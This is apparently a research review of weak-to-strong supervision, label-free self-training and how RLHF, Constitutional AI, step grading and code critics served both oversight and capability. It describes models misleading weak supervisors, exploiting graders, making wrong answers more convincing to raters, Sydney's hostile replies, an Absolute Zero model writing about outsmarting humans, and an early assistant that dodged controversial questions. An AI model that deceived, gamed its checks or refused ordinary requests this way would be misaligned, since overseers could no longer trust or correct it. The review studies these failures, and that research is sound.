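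where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 3, so it beats its supervisor. If it can represent only the large part, its error is 6 and it does worse. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always distinguish such cases. They construct two situations in which each supervisor and each student gives the same answers in both, but training on a given supervisor helps in one and does harm in the other. Telling the situations apart takes a few correct labels. Their results don't cover training a whole language model, but they suggest that a lab needs some reliable human labels to know whether weak supervision is working.

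A model that has read much of the internet can predict human errors well, such as raters' preference for long and flattering answers, so it can probably copy them easily. The models in the GPT-4 experiments had no similar practice at predicting smaller models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models may be much better at imitating people.

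PGR can also miss errors of this kind altogether. In preference data, the "true" labels are people's choices. If raters choose the flattering answer over the accurate one in a fifth of cases, the strong ceiling learns to do the same, and a student with a PGR of 1 flatters just as much.

### Measuring honesty while skill stays the same

An experiment could separate the gain in skill from any gain in alignment by measuring how much honesty weak supervision recovers. Researchers would start with a strong model that lies under pressure and ask it neutral questions to establish what it believes. A weak supervisor would then label the model's statements as honest or dishonest, including some that the supervisor can't judge well. After training the model on these labels, the researchers would test its honesty on statements that are hard for the supervisor to judge, and repeat the neutral questions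 to see whether its knowledge had changed.

Suppose the model starts with 80% accuracy on the neutral questions and is honest in 40% of the pressured cases. A copy trained on reliable honesty labels is honest in 80% of them. One weak-to-strong method leaves accuracy at 80% and raises honesty to 70%, which recovers 30 of the 40 available points, or 0.75. A second method raises accuracy to 88% and honesty to 41%, which recovers 1 of the 40 points, or 0.025. The second method would look better on an ordinary accuracy test, but only the first made the model noticeably more honest.

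This calculation starts from the student's own honesty before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. A weak model may well be more honest than a strong one, since honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* tended to fall as training compute rose. If the supervisor were honest in 85% of cases and the ceiling were 80%, the gap in the PGR formula would be negative and the result would be meaningless.

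The experiment should also include a student with an incentive to deceive, such as one rewarded in earlier training for misleading people about a certain subject. If the student became honest only about what the supervisor could check, the method would have failed in the case that matters most.

Published work covers parts of this design. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether fairness, privacy and robustness pass from a weak model to a strong one along with accuracy. Fairness meant giving favourable predictions to different groups at the same rate, and robustness meant coping with altered or unfamiliar text. Little of these properties carried over when neither model was specifically trained for them. When they trained both models for these properties, fairness and robustness improved substantially, but privacy didn't carry over.

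That is evidence against expecting good behaviour to follow automatically from a high PGR. It is weaker evidence that a supervisor can pass good behaviour on, because the largest improvements came when the strong model was also trained directly for the property. None of the three arrangements trained the strong model for fairness using labels from an ordinary supervisor, so the results don't show how much the fairer supervisor contributed. The properties also didn't include honesty or intent.

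Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures comes closer because it targets deception, among other failures, and reports fixes that didn't reduce capability. But it doesn't test whether a weak supervisor can elicit honesty from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues used a weak supervisor and conflicting rewards, but measured which answers the student preferred rather than whether its statements matched its beliefs. Combining their conflicting rewards with the honesty measure from *The MASK Benchmark* would fill most of this gap. Training time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least with small models, since each training run in the study with nine agents took less than two hours.

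## Self-improvement without human labels

Weak-to-strong training still needs a supervisor, even if a poor one, but other methods don't. In these, a model answers a set of questions, a procedure picks which answers to trust, and training reinforces those. Some researchers present this kind of self-improvement as a way to align models that people can't check, and others as a cheap way to make models better at mathematics and programming.

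### How internal coherence maximization works

The main alignment proposal of this kind is internal coherence maximization (ICM). *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes it as a way to elicit skills from a model that has only been pre-trained.

ICM relies on the fact that correct labels form a pattern. If a model sees 100 solutions to school mathematics problems, each correctly marked true or false, it can guess fairly well how to mark the next one. If the marks are random, they give it nothing to go on. ICM therefore searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

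U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The number α, usually 50, sets the weight of predictability. Under the rules for contradictions, two different answers to one problem can't both be true, and if A is better than B then B can't be better than A. Without these rules, the search could make the labels perfectly predictable but useless by labeling everything "true".

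The search goes as follows:

1. The program picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example, shows the model all the other labelled ones, and takes whichever label the model finds most probable. It can also return to an example that already has a label.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent way of labelling the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
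4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less and less often. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.
5. When the search is over, the researchers train the model on the labels.

Early mistakes usually do little damage because the program can revisit them. On a test of common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

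### How well it works

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares ICM with training on correct labels, or on crowd workers' labels for the task where no answer is simply correct:

| Task | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
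| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The last task was included because models are much better at it than people, who scored only about 60%. On the third task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of four people. ICM's model matched that vote more often than a model trained on one person's labels did, so human opinion was still the measure of success.

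The researchers also trained chat assistants with RLHF, using ICM's labels in place of human rankings. In a first version of the work, Anthropic reported that an assistant built this way from Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants did equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In both cases the judge was an Anthropic production reward model, itself presumably trained on human ratings.

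Human labels still had an advantage on hard questions. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

Much simpler methods get most of the same benefit. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving a model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones, probably because the examples made the task clear. They then fed the model's predictions back to it as new examples and removed contradictions, which closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Matching the performance of correct labels on these tests is therefore not very hard. The misconceptions test was also too easy, because ICM's consistency rule for it used the true labels to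 decide which answers had to match.

Label-free training also stopped matching training on correct labels when there was more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 training examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The label-free methods they tried gained less, and some collapsed to near chance. A large training run probably teaches a model new things, and a model can't learn from its own labels what it doesn't already know.

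They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They could have stopped at the peak only by checking against the true labels, which someone using the method in practice wouldn't have.

### Why consistency can stand in for labels

It is odd that a model can become more accurate by agreeing with itself. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation that covers ICM, debate between copies of a model, and the practice of feeding predictions back as examples. All of these, they argue, search exactly or approximately for answers with high coherence, which is the probability the model gives to the whole set of answers taken together:

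χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%, but only 17.5% together. Answering each question separately gives mustard and ketchup, with a coherence of −2.51. Answering them together gives mayonnaise on both, with a higher coherence of −1.74. Similarly, a model that is unsure about each of ten solutions may be much surer which set of ten verdicts makes sense.

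High coherence also limits how far a set of answers can disappoint. If N of the questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ,

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the accuracy of answers with a coherence of −20 can differ by at most 15 percentage points between the known questions and the full set. At a coherence of −200, the limit is 45 points, which is a very weak guarantee.

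The main theorem concerns which model should measure coherence. The guaranteed worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's expectations are as close as possible to whatever process produces the correct answers, and a pre-trained model is usually the closest available. Qiu and colleagues caution that this result covers only very unlucky outcomes, and a method with the best worst case can still do worse than others on ordinary problems.

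It also needs labels, because the formula puts no limit on the error when N = 0. For training without labels, Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that the model absorbed so many correct examples in pre-training that agreeing with the model amounts to agreeing with those examples. That is plausible for school mathematics, where most of what people write down is right.

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Their reply is that most conspiracy theories clash with the rest of the training data, so the model would give them a low probability. This reply works for fringe beliefs but is much weaker for mistakes that most writers share, because the training data supports those mistakes.

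Pushing coherence too far also does harm. In one experiment, a small Llama model began at 25% on school mathematics. Individual runs peaked at 46% on average, around the twentieth round, but by the fortieth the average had fallen to 36%. Qiu and colleagues warn that if a model's alignment consists of a bias its developers trained into it, such as writing in a way people can follow, a slight flaw in that bias lowers accuracy only slightly but can do unlimited damage to alignment. If so, rising accuracy is poor evidence that the model is still doing what people want.

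### The capability versions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces labels by majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, this raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the competition questions themselves, without their answers, but it also improved on other tests.

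At the start, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen when the wrong answers vary. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 40, and ten attempts give 12 three times, 40 once and six different wrong numbers. The label is 12, so four attempts get the wrong reward, but the other six correctly get nothing. If eight attempts instead give 12 and two give 40, all ten rewards are wrong, and training teaches the model to answer 12 every time.

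As in weak-to-strong training, shared errors are more harmful than scattered ones, which do little harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that fail because of an unlucky sample of answers from those that fail because the model's most common answer is wrong. More votes help only in the first case. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about the second, in which the vote reinforces a wrong consensus. Zuo and colleagues also found that the method depends on the model's prior knowledge. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest level of a mathematics test and 17 on the hardest.

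In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model also writes the questions. It proposes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model then predicts the output without running it. In other tasks, it works out the input, or writes the program from examples. The model also receives a reward for each task it proposes, equal to 1 minus its success rate on that task, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. A task it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. Training without human-written problems raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the model had not practised directly.

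Self-rewarding models score their own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B to prefer the answers it had scored higher. After three rounds, it ranked above Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on a chatbot leaderboard. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from its own judgments of scientific and medical answers as from those of models up to twenty times its size. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that both writes and judges answers may amplify its own biases.

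### Whether anything technical separates the two groups

ICM compares labels across different questions, while a majority vote compares answers to one question. This technical difference has little to do with safety, since a developer could use either method to train a model to be better at math. Rewards for consistent judgment also appear outside alignment research. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for making coherent judgments of its own answers and presents this as a way to improve capability.

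The stated motives overlap as well. Yuan and colleagues start from the idea that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, which is also the usual starting point for scalable oversight. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes its three main benchmarks as popular measures of capability.

*KnowRL* (2025) applies a consensus reward to a model's judgments of which tasks it can and can't do, rather than to its answers. The training procedure is much the same, but accurate judgments of its limits probably make a model safer to rely on.

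A more useful technical distinction is whether anything outside the model checks its answers. *Absolute Zero* checks them by running Python, which returns the same output whatever the model predicts. ICM, majority voting and self-rewarding rely only on the model's own judgments. By this standard, *Absolute Zero*, which is capability research, has a better safeguard against error than ICM, but only for questions that a program can check.

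The alignment researchers run tests that the capability researchers mostly don't, using cases in which a model could learn the wrong concept and still look successful. These tests are directly relevant to the argument for safety.

### Three premises

The case for treating label-free training as safety work holds only if human labels are sometimes wrong, the model's own consistent view is better, and that view includes what people want.

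There is plenty of evidence that bad human labels are worth replacing. The people who labelled training examples for the blog-post task were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. ICM also did better than labels from one crowd worker per question. But on hard questions it lost to 5,000 production-quality labels, so these results don't show that good labels are worth replacing.

The second premise holds in some cases. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong ones meant to convince. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. When the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. This is promising for oversight, but GPT-5 was deceptive only because the researchers told it to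 be, and a model trained to deceive might do so more carefully.

In other cases the consistent view is wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for labels of factual correctness on political statements from a fact-checking website, where a statement's truth was unrelated to its political leaning. Nearly every method they tried produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. They didn't run ICM itself, but they included a method that needs less compute and had given labels about as accurate as ICM's.

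A search for consistency would accept labels that mark everything from one party true and everything from the other false, because each label is easy to predict from the rest and none contradicts another. But if half of each party's statements are true, half of the labels are wrong.

Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere. When they added a remark to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another test, the methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on an unlabelled set that was 99% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that learned only from this set scored above 0.75. A method trained on human-made labels for a trivial task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the bigger of two models.

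The third premise fails whenever people want something the model has no basis to infer. ICM couldn't pick up the preference for poems about the sun because the instruction was only to say which poem was better. A hospital that wants its assistant never to discuss test results before a doctor has seen them would likewise have to state that rule.

Telling the model which concept to label may not be enough. When Canavan and colleagues asked for labels of sexually explicit comments, most methods' labels tracked toxicity about as closely as they tracked sexual explicitness, or more closely, apparently because toxicity is more salient to the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring coherence with an already aligned model, so that misaligned behaviour gets a low probability. That could work, but developers would first have to align that model, usually with human labels.

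### What people still supply

Label-free training takes a good deal of human work. Only some of it helps anyone notice a mistake.

| Human input | Example | Can a person catch an error with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Which answer is more helpful, harmless and honest?" | No, since the model can apply a different standard from the one in the prompt |
| Written principles | Rules for how an assistant should behave | Only by comparing the model's verdicts with a person's on real cases |
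| Consistency rules | Two different answers can't both be true | Only contradictions |
| Checkers | Python running a program | Yes, for whatever the checker measures |
| Questions and settings | Competition problems, how long to train | No, and choosing when to stop may itself require labels |
| Reading samples | Looking through a model's reasoning | Sometimes, if the fault is visible to the reader |
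| Held-out tests | Questions with trusted answers, kept out of training | Yes, on questions like those in the test |

*Absolute Zero* shows why an automatic checker isn't enough by itself. While working on a programming task, a Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checked only whether the model's answer was right, so the researchers caught that sentence by reading the output. They concluded that self-improving systems still need oversight.

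Held-out tests are the most dependable item in the table, and they can be small. Suppose a lab believes its model is 90% accurate, but the true figure is 60%. If experts label 200 test questions, the measured accuracy will usually fall within seven points of 60%, which is close enough to reveal the lab's mistake. Rare dangers are harder to test for. If one command in 100 is malicious, a random sample of 200 contains about two, so the lab has to add malicious examples on purpose.

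But experts can't supply the 200 answers for the tasks that motivate this research. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing until the failure is catastrophic, for instance if people rely on it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. A lab can still test the method on easier questions and plant the kinds of misleading patterns it worries about, such as a political slant or a character's opinion. A method that fails this test is not ready to use, but one that passes could still be following a pattern that nobody thought to plant.

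## Oversight methods that became ordinary tools for building stronger models

Weak-to-strong training and label-free training are too new for anyone to know what developers will mostly use them for. The record is clearer for four older methods: RLHF, AI feedback based on written principles, step-by-step grading of reasoning, and models that criticise code. Researchers presented each at least partly as a way to keep AI systems under human control, and developers later used them to build stronger models.

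For each method, we ask what safety problem it addressed and how much it helped, how much capability it added and who adopted it, and how soon someone else would have developed it anyway.

### Goals that nobody can write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that awards points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. Such a formula is easy to write for a video game with a score but much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a poor one can lead to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this problem to a wider concern that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

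"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used human choices in place of a formula for scoring a system's behaviour. A person watched two clips of the behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The rest of the method worked much as RLHF later did for GPT-3, with people comparing clips of newer behaviour as training went on. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons, or about 47 minutes of work at roughly four seconds each, produced results nearly as good as training on the true score. With 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula.

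One aim was to use little human supervision. These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so having a person score everything they did would have cost far too much. The new method needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that human labour cost about $36 and computing about $25, so cutting the labour further would have saved little.

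People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave all of it at the beginning, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but never to score, so the rallies went on and on.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later explained his reasons for the work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge its actions, and to train it on those judgments. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because human judgments cost too much. He wanted to remove that objection so that people would work on the more serious problems.

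The gain in capability was also expected. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that solving the problem could extend the reach of machine learning in general.

### A small trained model against a large untrained one

InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF version of GPT-3, showed how large that gain could be. Contractors preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred the RLHF version 85% of the time, or 71% if the original model's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

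RLHF also took little computing power. For the largest model it used 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times bigger, at least on the requests their customers sent. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capability.

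The contractors were judging how well the small model did what customers asked, not whether it knew as much as the large one, and much of the improvement probably came from eliciting abilities the model already had. RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading and translation, and the researchers mixed in more pre-training to limit the damage. But RLHF was still a capability gain, because people could do much more with the model.

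### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimates that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. In the discussion under Christiano's post, he estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited most of that to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it talked directly to ordinary users, was easy to try, and revealed progress that most people hadn't noticed. He also thought a model trained only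 to imitate good sample conversations would have had much the same effect.

Habryka defended the $10 billion with a rough calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, which is $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depends on how well products do, which is $50 billion to $125 billion.
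4. ChatGPT therefore has to account for between 8% and 20% of the part that depends on products.

Christiano had objected that if every important event in AI got credit on this scale, the credits would add up to far more than the total. One reply was that effects, unlike variances, don't have to add up to the total. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. A hundred events could therefore each have had a $10 billion effect without implying an absurdly large total.

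Habryka was using a much broader definition of AI investment than Christiano had assumed. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5% on that definition. He estimated overall that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected money attracted by ChatGPT to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, with perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

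These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only part of what made it successful. Habryka gives RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano doesn't give a share, but he thinks other training would have worked almost as well, so 10% is a reasonable stand-in.

| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | RLHF's part if its share is 10% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano, low) | 0.7 days | 3.5 days |
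| 4 weeks (Christiano, high) | 2.8 days | 14 days |
| 8 weeks (Habryka, low) | 5.6 days | 28 days |
| 16 weeks (Habryka, high) | 11 days | 56 days |

If each day of acceleration cancels out ten days of safety progress, 3.5 days of acceleration cancel out five weeks of work by the whole safety field, and 56 days cancel out about a year and a half. RLHF gave a small field a practical way to train language models on human judgments, which was probably worth five weeks of the field's work, but it is much harder to argue that it was worth a year and a half.

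ChatGPT also drew Google and Microsoft further into the race, which the table leaves out. This worried Habryka, who thought both companies were less careful than the labs that had been leading. A reader suggested that large companies might instead support regulation, since they can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors often can't.

### Bing's early chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft gave some users a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, earlier named Sydney, became notorious for hostile and bizarre replies. Habryka believed that Microsoft had spent a few months training it to imitate sample conversations, the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to switch to RLHF. If he was right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

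The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and accounts of the training conflict. Even if the guess is correct, Sydney may have been a poor example of imitation training. Another commenter pointed out that it often repeated itself, which some earlier models without RLHF didn't do. Sydney also read live search results, so users could publish text online in the hope that Sydney would find it. Microsoft kept the product running after limiting conversation length, so "unviable" was too strong.

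Microsoft's rush to respond to ChatGPT can't fully explain Sydney's behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The magazine couldn't confirm that the reply was real, but it resembled those that became famous three months later.

Two models that OpenAI sold to developers offer a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, against a reward model as well. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. A reader who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT much better. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either.

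The best figures come from the InstructGPT experiments, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only to imitate human-written answers, and 85% of the time to the original GPT-3. On the scale that reward models use, those rates correspond to leads of 1.0 and 1.7 points. If these leads can be added, imitation supplied about 0.7 points and the rest of RLHF about 1.0. That is evidence against the view that imitation alone works nearly as well as full RLHF, though more or better examples might have narrowed the gap.

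One commenter suspected that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw modest differences in ordinary use while Sydney caused a scandal. It would also mean that the commercial and safety gains were largely the same, since a chatbot that doesn't threaten its users is both safer and easier to sell. To the extent that Sydney is evidence that RLHF was commercially necessary, it is also evidence that RLHF made chatbots behave better.

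### What RLHF did for safety

On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text it had been given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it was no better without such a request and considerably worse when the prompt asked for toxic language. Ouyang and colleagues thought the greatest limitation of their models might be that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Later experiments showed that RLHF can also hide faults from the people who are supposed to catch them, for example by making wrong answers more convincing to human raters.

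Christiano also counts RLHF's benefits to research. Researchers can use it to deliberately train a model under a weak supervisor, let it learn to mislead that supervisor, and use a stronger one to see what went wrong. Debate and several other proposals for supervising advanced AI use the same techniques.

This second benefit arrived later than Christiano had planned. He expected debate and similar methods to start working on language models with about seven billion parameters, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considers this the strongest argument that his work didn't matter much. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that already worked on small models.

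It is hard to say how long they would have waited. Researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged following the same basic approach as work from 2012. Their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. Christiano is confident that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued that it would speed up commercial AI.

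Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that had no connection with Christiano's. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind trained its 2022 chatbot Sparrow on human judgments, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, worked on Sparrow too. The basic idea was old enough that somebody would surely have returned to it once language models became commercially valuable. Still, these connections make it plausible that the safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or more.

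### Feedback from written principles

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read through and see what a model learns from them. Anthropic also found that its raters rewarded evasive answers, so its assistant refused to discuss controversial topics. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) aimed to solve both problems by replacing human labels about harm with a short list of written principles.

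1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer according to one of 16 principles and rewrites it. It does this four times, and a second model learns from the rewritten answers.
3. The second model writes two answers to each request. An AI judge picks one according to a randomly chosen principle, for instance by asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give.
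4. A reward model learns from these choices, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

The AI judge made all 182,831 comparisons about harm, and people supplied another 135,296 about helpfulness. Crowd workers who tested the finished assistant found it less harmful than earlier assistants that were equally helpful, and it almost never dodged a question.

Part of that advantage came from a change in the test, as Bai and colleagues mention. The older assistant had learned from raters who rewarded evasion, but crowd workers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection. With too much training under the new method, the assistant also became preachy and told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any hostile request.

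In these experiments, AI feedback made the assistant less harmful without making it much more capable. The same procedure has a larger effect on capability when developers use it for other purposes. A developer who can describe a good legal summary in a paragraph can have a machine compare 100,000 summaries. Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback could eventually replace human labels for helpfulness as well. They also warned that their method had a dual use, because it makes it easier to train harmful systems and to release systems that people have hardly observed.

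Eight months earlier, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had described a method in which models rewrote their answers after reading comments and were then trained on the best rewrites. The comments came from people, but the rest closely resembles the first half of Anthropic's method. Only large models could do the rewriting. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and none of the smaller versions exceeded 9%. This suggests that AI feedback became practical once models were good enough, and that another lab would soon have used it.

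AI companies paid professionals to write criteria, and by 2026 these had made AI feedback a normal part of commercial training, often for tasks that have little to do with avoiding harm. The safety benefit is real but limited. Anyone can read and debate 16 principles, which isn't true of 100,000 labels, but the principles alone don't show how the AI judge interprets them.

### Grading each step

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and training that rewards only the final answer reinforces that reasoning too. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people grade solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time, stopping at the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 step labels and used them to train a grading model to predict whether each step was correct.

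The grader multiplies the probabilities that each step is right to get the probability that the whole solution is right, which is its score. If five steps each have a 95% chance of being right, the score is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 0.16. The researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers.

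Lightman and colleagues argued that step grading is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow. Since it also raised accuracy, they said it had a negative alignment tax. But they measured only accuracy and did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the grader, so the experiment provides no evidence that step grading makes a model's reasoning more honest. Uesato and colleagues had already compared the same two kinds of grading in 2022, using simpler problems, and found similar accuracy with both.

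Unlike the other methods here, step grading at first needed more human supervision. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but people had to check the steps. Other researchers soon found ways to grade steps without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. If only one of eight succeeds from the next step, that step scores 0.125 and is probably a mistake.

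This saves much labour but gives up much of the safety argument. The score measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer rather than whether a person would accept it. A step with a false claim can score 1 if the claim doesn't prevent a right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a similar change in work on AI agents, where researchers often can't tell whether a single action was correct and so estimate this from the eventual outcome.

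People disagree about how much step grading contributed to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and have driven much of the progress since 2024. OpenAI published the 2023 paper and later released the first well-known reasoning model, but it has not revealed the full training method. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1, its reasoning model from January 2025. Its developers mainly rewarded correct final answers and reported that step graders had not worked well for them. R1 shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without step grading, but not whether OpenAI did so.

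Research from 2026 gives step graders a supporting role. According to *VeriGate* (2026), they help a model learn faster by locating its mistakes, but a model trained directly against one can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. Some researchers therefore replace the learned grader with a program. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning in a fixed format, and a program extracts each claim and checks it against known rules or a solver. This check restores some of the original safety benefit, because a wrong claim lowers the model's reward even if the answer is right. The method works only where a program can check whether the claims are true.

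### Models that criticise code

OpenAI developed its critique models for a time when even experienced people can no longer tell whether an AI system's work is correct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written.

Training a critic is difficult because the people rating its critiques may also miss the mistakes. To solve this, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to working answers and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. After training, a search procedure generated 28 possible critiques and balanced thoroughness against the risk of inventing problems.

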